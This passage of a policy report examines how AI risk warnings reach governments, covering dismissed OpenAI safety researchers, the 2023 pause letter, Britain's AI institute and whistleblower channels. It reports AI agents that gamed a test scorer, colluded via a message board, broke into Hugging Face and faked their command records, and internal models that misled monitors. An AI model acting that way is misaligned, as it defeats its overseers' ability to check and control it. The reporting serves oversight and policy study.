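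OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. In a 9 October statement quoted by Financial Express, the company said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" going beyond what the researchers described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with a researcher then at Redwood, according to Constantin.

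The researchers say these reasons are pretexts. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his final call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says he was told only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she asked its IT staff to remove that access, and that she told the executive immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

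In their letter, the three also deny being the source of a press report about OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They say board members and senior executives cleared their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

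Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers say they have no written record of the conversations they describe. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers say the company was writing its rules during the investigation, so they may have believed they were following normal practice while managers saw a serious breach. A similar dispute began in January, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

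If OpenAI staff believe that three colleagues lost their jobs for talking to outside evaluators, some will stop talking to them, even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals. The researchers say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible, and it makes silence from inside OpenAI less reassuring than it used to be.

The case is weaker evidence of what would happen to an employee who warned the government. These three had been talking to non-profits, at least partly as a task the company gave them, and nobody has claimed that OpenAI dismissed them for contacting an official. The case also doesn't show that staff will stop giving warnings, since many spoke to journalists the following month. They may warn anonymously, which protects them but makes it harder for an official to judge their record or ask follow-up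 questions.

In a letter on 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Casar asked Altman what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They requested an answer by 13 November, but they were still in the minority and could not compel one.

### The November report and the new Congress

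On 24 November, three weeks after the midterm elections, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that the companies' most powerful unreleased models could not be released safely. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some sources described internal models that had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some also felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

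This information was more current than a former employee could give, and it concerned systems that outsiders could not test. But officials received it secondhand, from people they could not identify. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that the sources also disagreed about the remedy, with some considering the problem technical and fixable and others wanting the companies to stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

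The next day, several Democratic senators demanded action. Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies, and Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until next year. Sanders repeated his call to halt advanced AI development. These were only statements, and Democrats would not control either chamber until January. Casar suggested, more practically, that the public hear directly from the employees giving the warnings. Under questioning, the employees could explain what they had seen and how often, which would let officials distinguish evidence from fear.

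Anthropic's share price is little help in judging whether such warnings are hype. The company had just gone public, and its shares fell below their initial price on the morning of the Axios report. They rose more than 10% on 30 November, when Amodei published an essay calling for government power to halt development of dangerous models. Other news affected the shares on both days.

Amodei's essay asked for much of what his more worried employees might have wanted. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. He also said Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks. Hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our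 control’*. Executives and staff still differed over how far to trust the companies in the meantime, but officials could no longer easily dismiss the staff as a disgruntled minority.

The elections had given Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to assess incidents quickly and tell Congress what caused them. It can do this without a House vote, but it has no power to demand documents.

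| Federal proposal | First step | Position at the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection for AI staff | Introduced in May 2025 | Pending in early November |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Trahan was reworking it, without Obernolte's agreement so far |
| Ban on superintelligence | Unveiled in September 2026 | In committee in November |
| Select committee on AI | Proposed in September 2026 | Undecided, with some incoming committee leaders lobbying against it |

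The incoming committee leaders opposed the select committee to protect their jurisdictions, as some members had in September. The House will decide which select committees to create when it adopts its rules in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, while Schumer had not stated a position on it.

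By 4 December Congress had no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain or whether it should override state rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats are expected to be 11 votes short of that in the Senate and 31 short in the House.

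AI company staff are much more likely to get a hearing in 2027 than a law, because a hearing needs neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature. Democrats gain the power to subpoena witnesses when Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and they could use it to question AI company staff, as New York did. But they may investigate Nvidia first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) describes the investigations that lawmakers promised in late November, most of which concern Nvidia, after reports alleging that Huang had an affair with a suspected Chinese agent. Casar had to argue that the employees' warnings were "just as important as the news from Nvidia yesterday".

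## How warnings from outside AI researchers are received

No AI company can fire an outside researcher for talking to officials, but outsiders can't see most of what the companies do. Until recently, they had to argue mainly from published results and from where they thought the technology was heading. This was the basis for two public warnings in the spring of 2023.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

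In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter to AI developers. The signatories asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did about 2,000 others within days, most of them academics and policy professionals.

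According to TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*, the White House and lawmakers generally did not acknowledge the letter calling for a pause, and Senator Gary Peters, who had led a hearing on AI that month, made no statement about it. When a reporter raised the letter at a daily briefing, the White House press secretary said that a process covering AI's risks was already under way and pointed to the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which the administration had published the year before. The blueprint was only guidance. It dealt with problems such as biased algorithms and did not address the signatories' main fear, but citing it let her answer the question without discussing whether a pause was a good idea.

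In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. The March open letter calling for a pause in training such models was at most one of many influences on the order. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No company paused, and Elon Musk announced his own AI company within four months of signing the letter, which gave sceptical officials a fair reason to discount his signature.

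On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, as well as the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. They did not propose any measures, so a government could agree with them without committing to any action.

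### Rishi Sunak's taskforce and summit

Soon after the statement appeared, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully. By the end of the year his government had a taskforce on advanced AI, had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and had founded a permanent institute. The order of events suggests that the researchers deserve only some of the credit for this.

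| 2023 | Warnings and meetings | What the UK government did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | | Announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots |
| Late March | Pause letter | Published a policy that relied on existing regulators |
| 24 April | | Gave the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak | Acknowledged that they had discussed "existential threats" |
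| 30 May | Extinction statement | |
| 7 June | | Announced the summit |
| 18 June | | Named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair |
| 1–2 November | | Held the summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute |

Ministers had announced the taskforce before either warning. At first they wanted it largely to help Britain build and adopt AI, and its focus on extreme risks came later. Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had written in the Financial Times in April that the race to build "God-like AI" should slow down. Two months later he was leading the taskforce, with an official budget. In his first progress report, he described its work as a mission from the prime minister and said that his department had only one full-time employee working on frontier AI when he arrived. Bengio, who had signed both warnings, joined the taskforce's advisory board.

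Sunak had his own reasons to be interested. He had long wanted Britain to lead in technology, and in June he told a London audience that the country should become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. A summit also gave the leader of an unpopular government international prominence. When he made the case for the institute in October, he relied on risk assessments written by officials, with contributions from the intelligence agencies, rather than on open letters. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over the most extreme risks.

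The researchers' warnings probably influenced the taskforce's purpose more than its existence. The government acted within months rather than years because Sunak, who sponsored the work, had authority over every department. Without the warnings, he might well have held a summit about investment. The government had planned in March to leave AI to its existing regulators, and it might have done so if Sunak had not taken an interest.

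### An institute without a law

At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models, but Britain's AI Safety Institute had no power to demand a model or block its release. Sunak had already said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

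Six months later, 25 AI scientists and other experts, including Hinton, wrote in the journal *Science* that progress since Bletchley had been insufficient. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* reports that they asked governments to fund expert oversight far better. The experts pointed out that the American institute for AI safety had $10 million a year, while the country's food and drug regulator had $6.7 billion. More than two years later, the budget of the institute's successor, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was no larger.

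In Britain, Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that included binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The new government repeated the intention in its first legislative programme, but no bill followed. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. In September 2026, nearly three years after the institute was founded, the government's update on its AI policy still listed no bill on frontier AI. That month the government also rejected the superintelligence ban that ControlAI had drafted.

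Sunak could create the institute with public money, asking the companies only for cooperation, whereas a binding law needs time in Parliament and imposes costs on companies that ministers hope will invest in Britain. An institute can also reduce the pressure for a law, because ministers can point to it when asked what the government is doing.

The institute has served partly as a substitute for legislation, but it has also given the government people who understand the models, whom officials would need to write a good law or enforce it. It has also issued its own warnings, such as the letter Burnham read to MPs. British researchers therefore gained a respected ally inside the state, though it could not make Parliament act.

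### The sceptics' replies

Sceptics have made three main objections to researchers' forecasts of catastrophe: that they lack evidence, distract from present harms, and serve somebody's interests.

Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, questioned the evidence for the warnings. When the pause letter appeared, she told TechTarget that its scenarios were far removed from what language models could do. In December 2023 the Senate invited her to a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios". In her written statement, Omaar (2023) compared fears of "God-like AI", Hogarth's phrase, with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and she argued that halting the research would have been a mistake. She urged senators to stay clear-eyed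 about "grandiose, uncertain claims".

The comparison with the collider is weaker than it looks, because physicists could check that fear. Cosmic rays have hit the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider's collisions, without causing the damage people feared. Nobody has a similar record for machines more capable than people. Omaar still thought officials had to contend with the risk from AI, because experts disagreed and policymakers could not tell which side was right. She suggested an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would agree on tests for human-level AI, watch for it and alert the world if it appeared.

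To address the lack of evidence, the *Science* paper proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. A government that doubts the forecast can still adopt such rules, because they impose little burden if the capabilities never arrive. Jan Brauner, a co-author, also replied that spaceflight, nuclear weapons and the internet had all gone from science fiction to reality within years. These examples are a reason not to dismiss a danger for sounding like science fiction, although many other ideas from science fiction have not become real.

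The complaint that warnings about future AI risks distract from present harms came from people who wanted more regulation of AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a paper on the dangers of language models together, answered the open letter calling for a pause in AI development within days. They wrote that its signatories were worrying about a hypothetical future while companies exploited workers, took other people's data and flooded the internet with synthetic text. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, told Sunak that it had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

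Researchers who fear catastrophe usually reply that governments can deal with both immediate and catastrophic harms, and that testing models and holding companies liable would help with both. Warnings about extinction do not seem to distract the public from immediate harms. In experiments with about 10,800 participants, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people in Britain and the United States news about extinction risk. The participants remained more worried about AI's immediate harms than about extinction. But a summit has a fixed number of sessions and an MP's office has a few hours a week for AI, so the complaint about distraction may be more accurate about officials than about the public, and it was at least partly right about the Bletchley summit.

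Others have questioned the warners' interests. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team, argued that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by big technology companies. That reply defends Hinton better than it defends the company heads who signed the same statement. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made much the same accusation against Anthropic.

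The funders of safety groups have faced similar suspicion. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was supporting a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards remote dangers. The programme said it did not direct their work. An official who discounts safety groups because of their funding should also discount critics such as ITIF, whose supporters include large technology companies. A shared funder doesn't show that a warning is wrong, but it makes the groups' warnings less independent of each other.

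### METR and Redwood's report on the break-in

The demand for evidence became easier to meet after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spend six days at its offices and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done. Their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. They took no payment from OpenAI for it. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the three say they note any omission that is important to their conclusions.

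OpenAI had been testing whether its agents could exploit flaws in software, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for a way to cheat and noticed one another through a shared store of software. They set up a message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

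Agents also learned to make their records show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some fakery of this kind, all small in scale. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated reasoning was always about tricking the automatic scorer, though news reports often described the fakery as an attempt to deceive people. An official deciding how alarmed to be could learn these facts about the fakery from the report, including the ones that made the incident less sinister.

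The report was unmandated, and it was closer to a record than a warning to officials. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, gave the warning in a separate essay, where she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to AI systems taking over. Other people could accept every number in the report and still disagree with her judgement.

The first official response was discouraging. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on 4 September that several lawmakers had asked for hearings on the break-in, including 20 representatives who wrote to the Speaker, but Irwin could find no committee preparing one. A congressional aide told her that the requests seemed to have vanished "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until 14 September, and members were also busy with the budget, the war in Iran and their own elections.

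Within a week, Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September, citing the METR and Redwood findings about the scale of the agents' cooperation. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he also complained that the report's investigators could not query the unreleased model behind 95% of the attack activity, and he asked OpenAI for documents by 1 October.

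Hawley also said there was evidence that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. Wijk and colleagues had not determined when OpenAI found out, so that charge needed other evidence. Kapko (2026) notes in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that, besides the records, Hawley referred to that week's warnings from Jacob Coxon and from Evan Hubinger, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

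On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Hawley told Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, that Altman had declined to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, did appear, so an unmandated report became testimony that a legislature had requested. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he says that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems".

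No senator was reported to have disputed that the break-in happened or that it was serious, but they disagreed about the remedy. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, as makers of other products do. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, who had not responded to the pause letter in 2023, said the same concern left policymakers "between a rock and a hard place." Ruben Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

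### Hinton's hour at the Capitol

Hinton has rarely struggled to get a hearing. After he left Google in 2023, he said that he was getting a request to talk every two minutes and that he would share his views with the White House and Bernie Sanders (Fortune, 2023). *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025) describes his public discussion of AI with Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025. When Sanders invited him to brief members of Congress on 16 September 2026, the senator had for years agreed with much of what Hinton said.

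Hinton based his warning that Congress had about a year to act on his judgement of where the technology was going. He told reporters afterwards that forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive had shrunk from decades to a few years, and that AI was now helping to design better AI. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported that week that Hinton called the risk of losing control significant but said experts were guessing at the odds.

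The meeting left officials and the public with little to examine. Fourlis points out that it was a briefing rather than a hearing, so no one gave sworn testimony or took minutes. Outsiders know about it only from what people told journalists afterwards. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), no one from the large AI companies was due to speak, so nobody was there to contest his account on their behalf. Privacy may have helped members ask questions they would have avoided in public, but nobody can now check how well he answered them.

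Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). Afterwards Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that only minutes were left to gain real control over AI agents. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a species superior to humans and endangering them would be worth taking seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. His 1% argument applies cost-benefit reasoning to a very large loss, so it does not depend on a precise forecast from Hinton.

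Kennedy also tried to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on superintelligence before the briefing; Irwin reported the announcement on 4 September. No official action can be traced to the briefing with any confidence.

| | METR and Redwood's report | Hinton's briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | OpenAI's records of one event | Judgement about future systems |
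| What officials could check | Figures, methods and stated limits | Very little, since nobody took minutes |
| Audience | Anyone, then a Senate subcommittee | Invited members, nearly all of them Democrats |
| Official action afterwards | A Senate investigation and a hearing that both used its findings | Statements of concern, and a ban announced before the briefing |

### Whether the incident or the warner moved officials

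In the table, the warning based on records fared better than the one based on judgement, but the two warnings were connected. According to Curi, Cotra was on the guest list for Hinton's briefing, and Hinton called the break-in a "little Chernobyl". Coxon resigned between the report and Hawley's letter. Hawley also chaired a subcommittee and belonged to the majority party, while Sanders had neither advantage.

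Several lawmakers had acted before either warning. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. By the end of the month, weeks before the METR and Redwood report, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced their kill-switch bill. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Lieu's office, links the bill directly to that disclosure. Jay Obernolte used the incident to argue for more money for the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

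METR had also warned of this kind of behaviour earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's May 2026 report on 44 incidents in which agents at large AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments or hiding what they had done. No hearing like Hawley's followed before July. Hinton had been giving his warning for three years. In both cases, official interest rose after the break-in even though the warner was the same, which is fairly good evidence that the incident mattered more than who gave the warning.

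Senate talks followed a similar course. The break-in led party leaders and committee members to reopen old proposals for AI rules, according to SBS News. Semafor reported that support for a bipartisan bill was already growing privately a week before Hinton spoke. Two days before the briefing, Gold and Wu (2026) still found no consensus in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the Senate talks would let the industry police itself. After the briefing, Ted Cruz said it was still unclear whether the two parties could agree.

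The break-in is probably why officials paid attention, while the investigators influenced what they asked. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, but the independent investigators added that hundreds of agents had cooperated and had worked out how to falsify their records, which allowed Hawley to ask OpenAI specific questions. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents. Outside researchers are among the few people who could find them.

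Officials also tend to respond to an incident in proportion to its size. A break-in is evidence that companies can't contain their agents, and Hawley's answer was to make the companies pay for the damage. It is weaker evidence that AI will become far more capable than people, which is Hinton's fear, and liability would be little use after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue. Officials still have to rely on judgement about that danger.

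### Helping governments with goals they already hold

Researchers can't count on an incident happening when they need one, and the officials they deal with usually have other priorities. Their standing with governments fell sharply after the Bletchley summit. By the Paris summit in early 2025, the hosts had dropped "safety" from the title, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

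In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience still recommends making better arguments for AI safety. But she suggests that researchers also accept the current level of interest and look for measures that reduce the danger while serving goals the government already has. A government that wants growth might pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would also help against engineered diseases. One that wants to spot useful technology early needs staff who can assess what new models can do, and those staff would also notice dangerous abilities. Almost any government wants to be ready for a large cyberattack.

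Much of what worked in this field fits her advice. Sunak wanted Britain to lead in technology, and an AI safety institute let him claim that it did. Obernolte already wanted a stronger testing centre before he cited the break-in. Such measures have benefits that don't depend on *p* in the rule *p* × *L* > *C*, so an official can support them while thinking catastrophe very unlikely.

Whittlestone insists that the benefit to the government must be genuine. An official who discovers that a policy presented as good for growth was really meant for safety will trust the next proposal less, and probably other researchers' proposals too. Even when the benefit is genuine, her approach has a limit. Some researchers think that companies must slow down, which would serve no existing goal of a government trying to win the AI race. Helping with cyber defence may earn these researchers a hearing, but they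 eventually have to ask for something the official does not want. The government's goals can also change after researchers have helped, as they did when ministers renamed Britain's institute and changed its focus.

Her last suggestion is to have proposals ready for when interest returns, and she said a high-profile AI failure might bring it back. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within about ten days of OpenAI's disclosure. In mid-September, with the House about to leave for the elections, Lieu hoped for a vote before the end of the year.

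## Channels that oblige government to receive a warning

Having a proposal ready helps only if officials become interested again. A formal channel can work even while they are uninterested, because someone in government has to receive the warnings sent through it.

A channel can guarantee a named recipient, confidentiality, protection from retaliation, a technical assessment and a reply, but a warner can get one of these without the others. Ministers replied to the parliamentary fire safety group, but nobody had to assess what it had written. NASA's engineers could assess the damage to Columbia very well, but no manager had to receive their request for photographs. No channel can sensibly guarantee that officials will act on every report, because whoever filed the most reports would then control policy.

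### Pilots and structural engineers

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United told its own pilots about it, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

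The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral recipient, with the FAA paying. Anyone who sees a hazard, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. At least two analysts with aviation experience read each report, and they can phone the reporter. They then date-stamp and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and keep no copy. If the hazard looks serious, they alert whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer.

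NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Pilots also have a personal incentive to report, because the FAA generally won't fine or suspend them for unintentional violations they report within ten days. It makes exceptions for crimes, accidents and recent offenders. An AI researcher who reports a worrying trend gets no comparable protection, so an AI version of the system might receive far fewer reports.

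NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, and it doesn't have to tell the reporter what happened next. It can count its alerts, and some recipients write back to say what they changed. It is much harder to say how many accidents this has prevented, because flying became far safer over the same decades for many reasons. One was a device that warns crews when the ground is close, which the FAA required on airliners after the TWA crash.

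Britain has had a similar scheme for buildings since 2005, when engineering institutions set up Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety, or CROSS. Its staff remove identifying details from each report, experts add comments and CROSS publishes the result. It has received somewhat more than a thousand reports in two decades, perhaps as many as NASA gets in a week. CROSS added fire safety in 2021, after Grenfell. It can't offer immunity from a regulator, and it depends on building owners to take its advice.

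The government can take years to act fully on a CROSS alert. In 2018 the roof of a primary school in Kent collapsed at a weekend, when the building was empty. The roof was made of a lightweight concrete used in many public buildings after the war. The committee behind CROSS warned in May 2019 that planks of this concrete from before 1980 had outlived their expected life and that owners should consider replacing them. The government had also warned school owners, and it later surveyed schools to find the planks. But it didn't tell schools to close the affected buildings until 31 August 2023, days before the start of term, after planks that engineers had not considered urgent had failed that summer. More than 100 schools received the instruction.

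Officials therefore had a competent assessment four years early, but a new incident prompted them to act, much as the Hugging Face break-in did with AI. The alert was probably still useful, because without the earlier warnings and surveys the government would have known much less about which schools to call.

### Duties to reply

Officials have a duty to answer a stranger only when a particular rule creates one. By convention, the British government undertakes to answer a select committee's report within two months, though departments sometimes miss the deadline. This covers an outside expert's warning only if the committee adopts it. Anyone can send evidence to an open inquiry, but the committee chooses what to inquire into. The government also promises a written response to any petition on Parliament's website that gets 10,000 signatures. An unsolicited warning can qualify, though the number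 of signatures is little evidence that the warning is right.

A coroner's recommendations have more legal force, since the recipient must answer within 56 days, but the deadline mostly ensures a reply rather than action. The coroner who investigated the Lakanal House fire wrote to the Secretary of State in March 2013, and he replied in May, within the deadline. The guidance she wanted reviewed was still in place when Grenfell Tower burned four years later.

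Dutch law makes more allowance for unrequested advice. Under a framework act that took effect in 1997, official advisory councils can advise on their own initiative as well as on request. Ministers are normally expected to give parliament their position within three months, and in practice they respond to unrequested advice too. But the government appoints the members of these councils, and an independent researcher with a warning has to persuade a council to adopt it.

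American law imposes a stronger duty. Any interested person can petition a federal agency to make a rule, and an agency that refuses must give its reasons, which a court can often review. In October 1999 a group of small organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that its reasons were inadequate because they did not address whether the gases endangered the public. In 2009 the agency found that the gases did endanger the public.

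The petition was an unmandated warning, and it survived a change of government because the agency had a duty to give reasons. It took ten years, and it worked because Congress had already given the agency power over air pollution from cars. Anyone seeking federal limits on the training of advanced AI this way would first have to find an agency with the power to impose them.

### California's two channels

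California's SB 53 has separate channels for incidents and for employees' concerns. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, they must instead alert an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The office must also give the public a way to report incidents (LegiScan, *CA SB53*), so an independent researcher who discovers that a model has escaped its developer's control can tell the state. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

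The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes death or injury caused by a model after its developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether their faked records met the test for deception. Even a well-founded forecast doesn't count as an incident.

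SB 53 protects some warnings by employees about dangers that break no law. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The employee can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The law also protects reports of breaches of SB 53 itself.

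However, the protection covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text on FindLaw. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might well not have qualified. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job has a weaker claim to protection than a safety researcher who was looking for it, although other California law protects employees generally when they report illegal acts.

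SB 53 also puts the duty to reply on the company. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update an employee who raises a concern every month on what they are doing about it. The attorney general doesn't have to tell the employee anything.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well these channels work. Incident reports and covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Sidley. The exemption protects the people who make the reports, but it also hides what officials did with them. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor annual summaries of incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety (Counsel Stack reproduces the clause).

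Officials should at least be able to compare a warning with what the developer has reported. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If an employee reported that a summary left out a worrying test, an official could ask the developer for it. But the developer writes the summary, so the office needs someone who can tell when an assessment is inadequate.

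### The European Union's tool

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. People who work or have worked with an AI company can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. The AI Office can ask them questions through the tool without learning who they are, so it can follow up on an anonymous report more easily than on an unsigned letter.

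The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants from retaliation when they report a breach they learned of through work. It was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. They need reasonable grounds for believing what they report, but are protected even if it turns out to be wrong. A national authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days. It has three months, or six if it can justify the delay, to tell the person what it has done or plans to do and why.

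These deadlines are addressed to national authorities, so it is less clear how far they bind the AI Office, an EU body. Even so, the directive is the only one of these AI channels that requires a public authority to explain itself to the person who gave the warning.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches, including ones that are very likely to happen. An employee who believes the company has followed every rule and is still heading for disaster has no breach to report. The EU's AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. If a company ignored signs that it might lose control of a model, that could itself be a breach.

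### The American whistleblower bill

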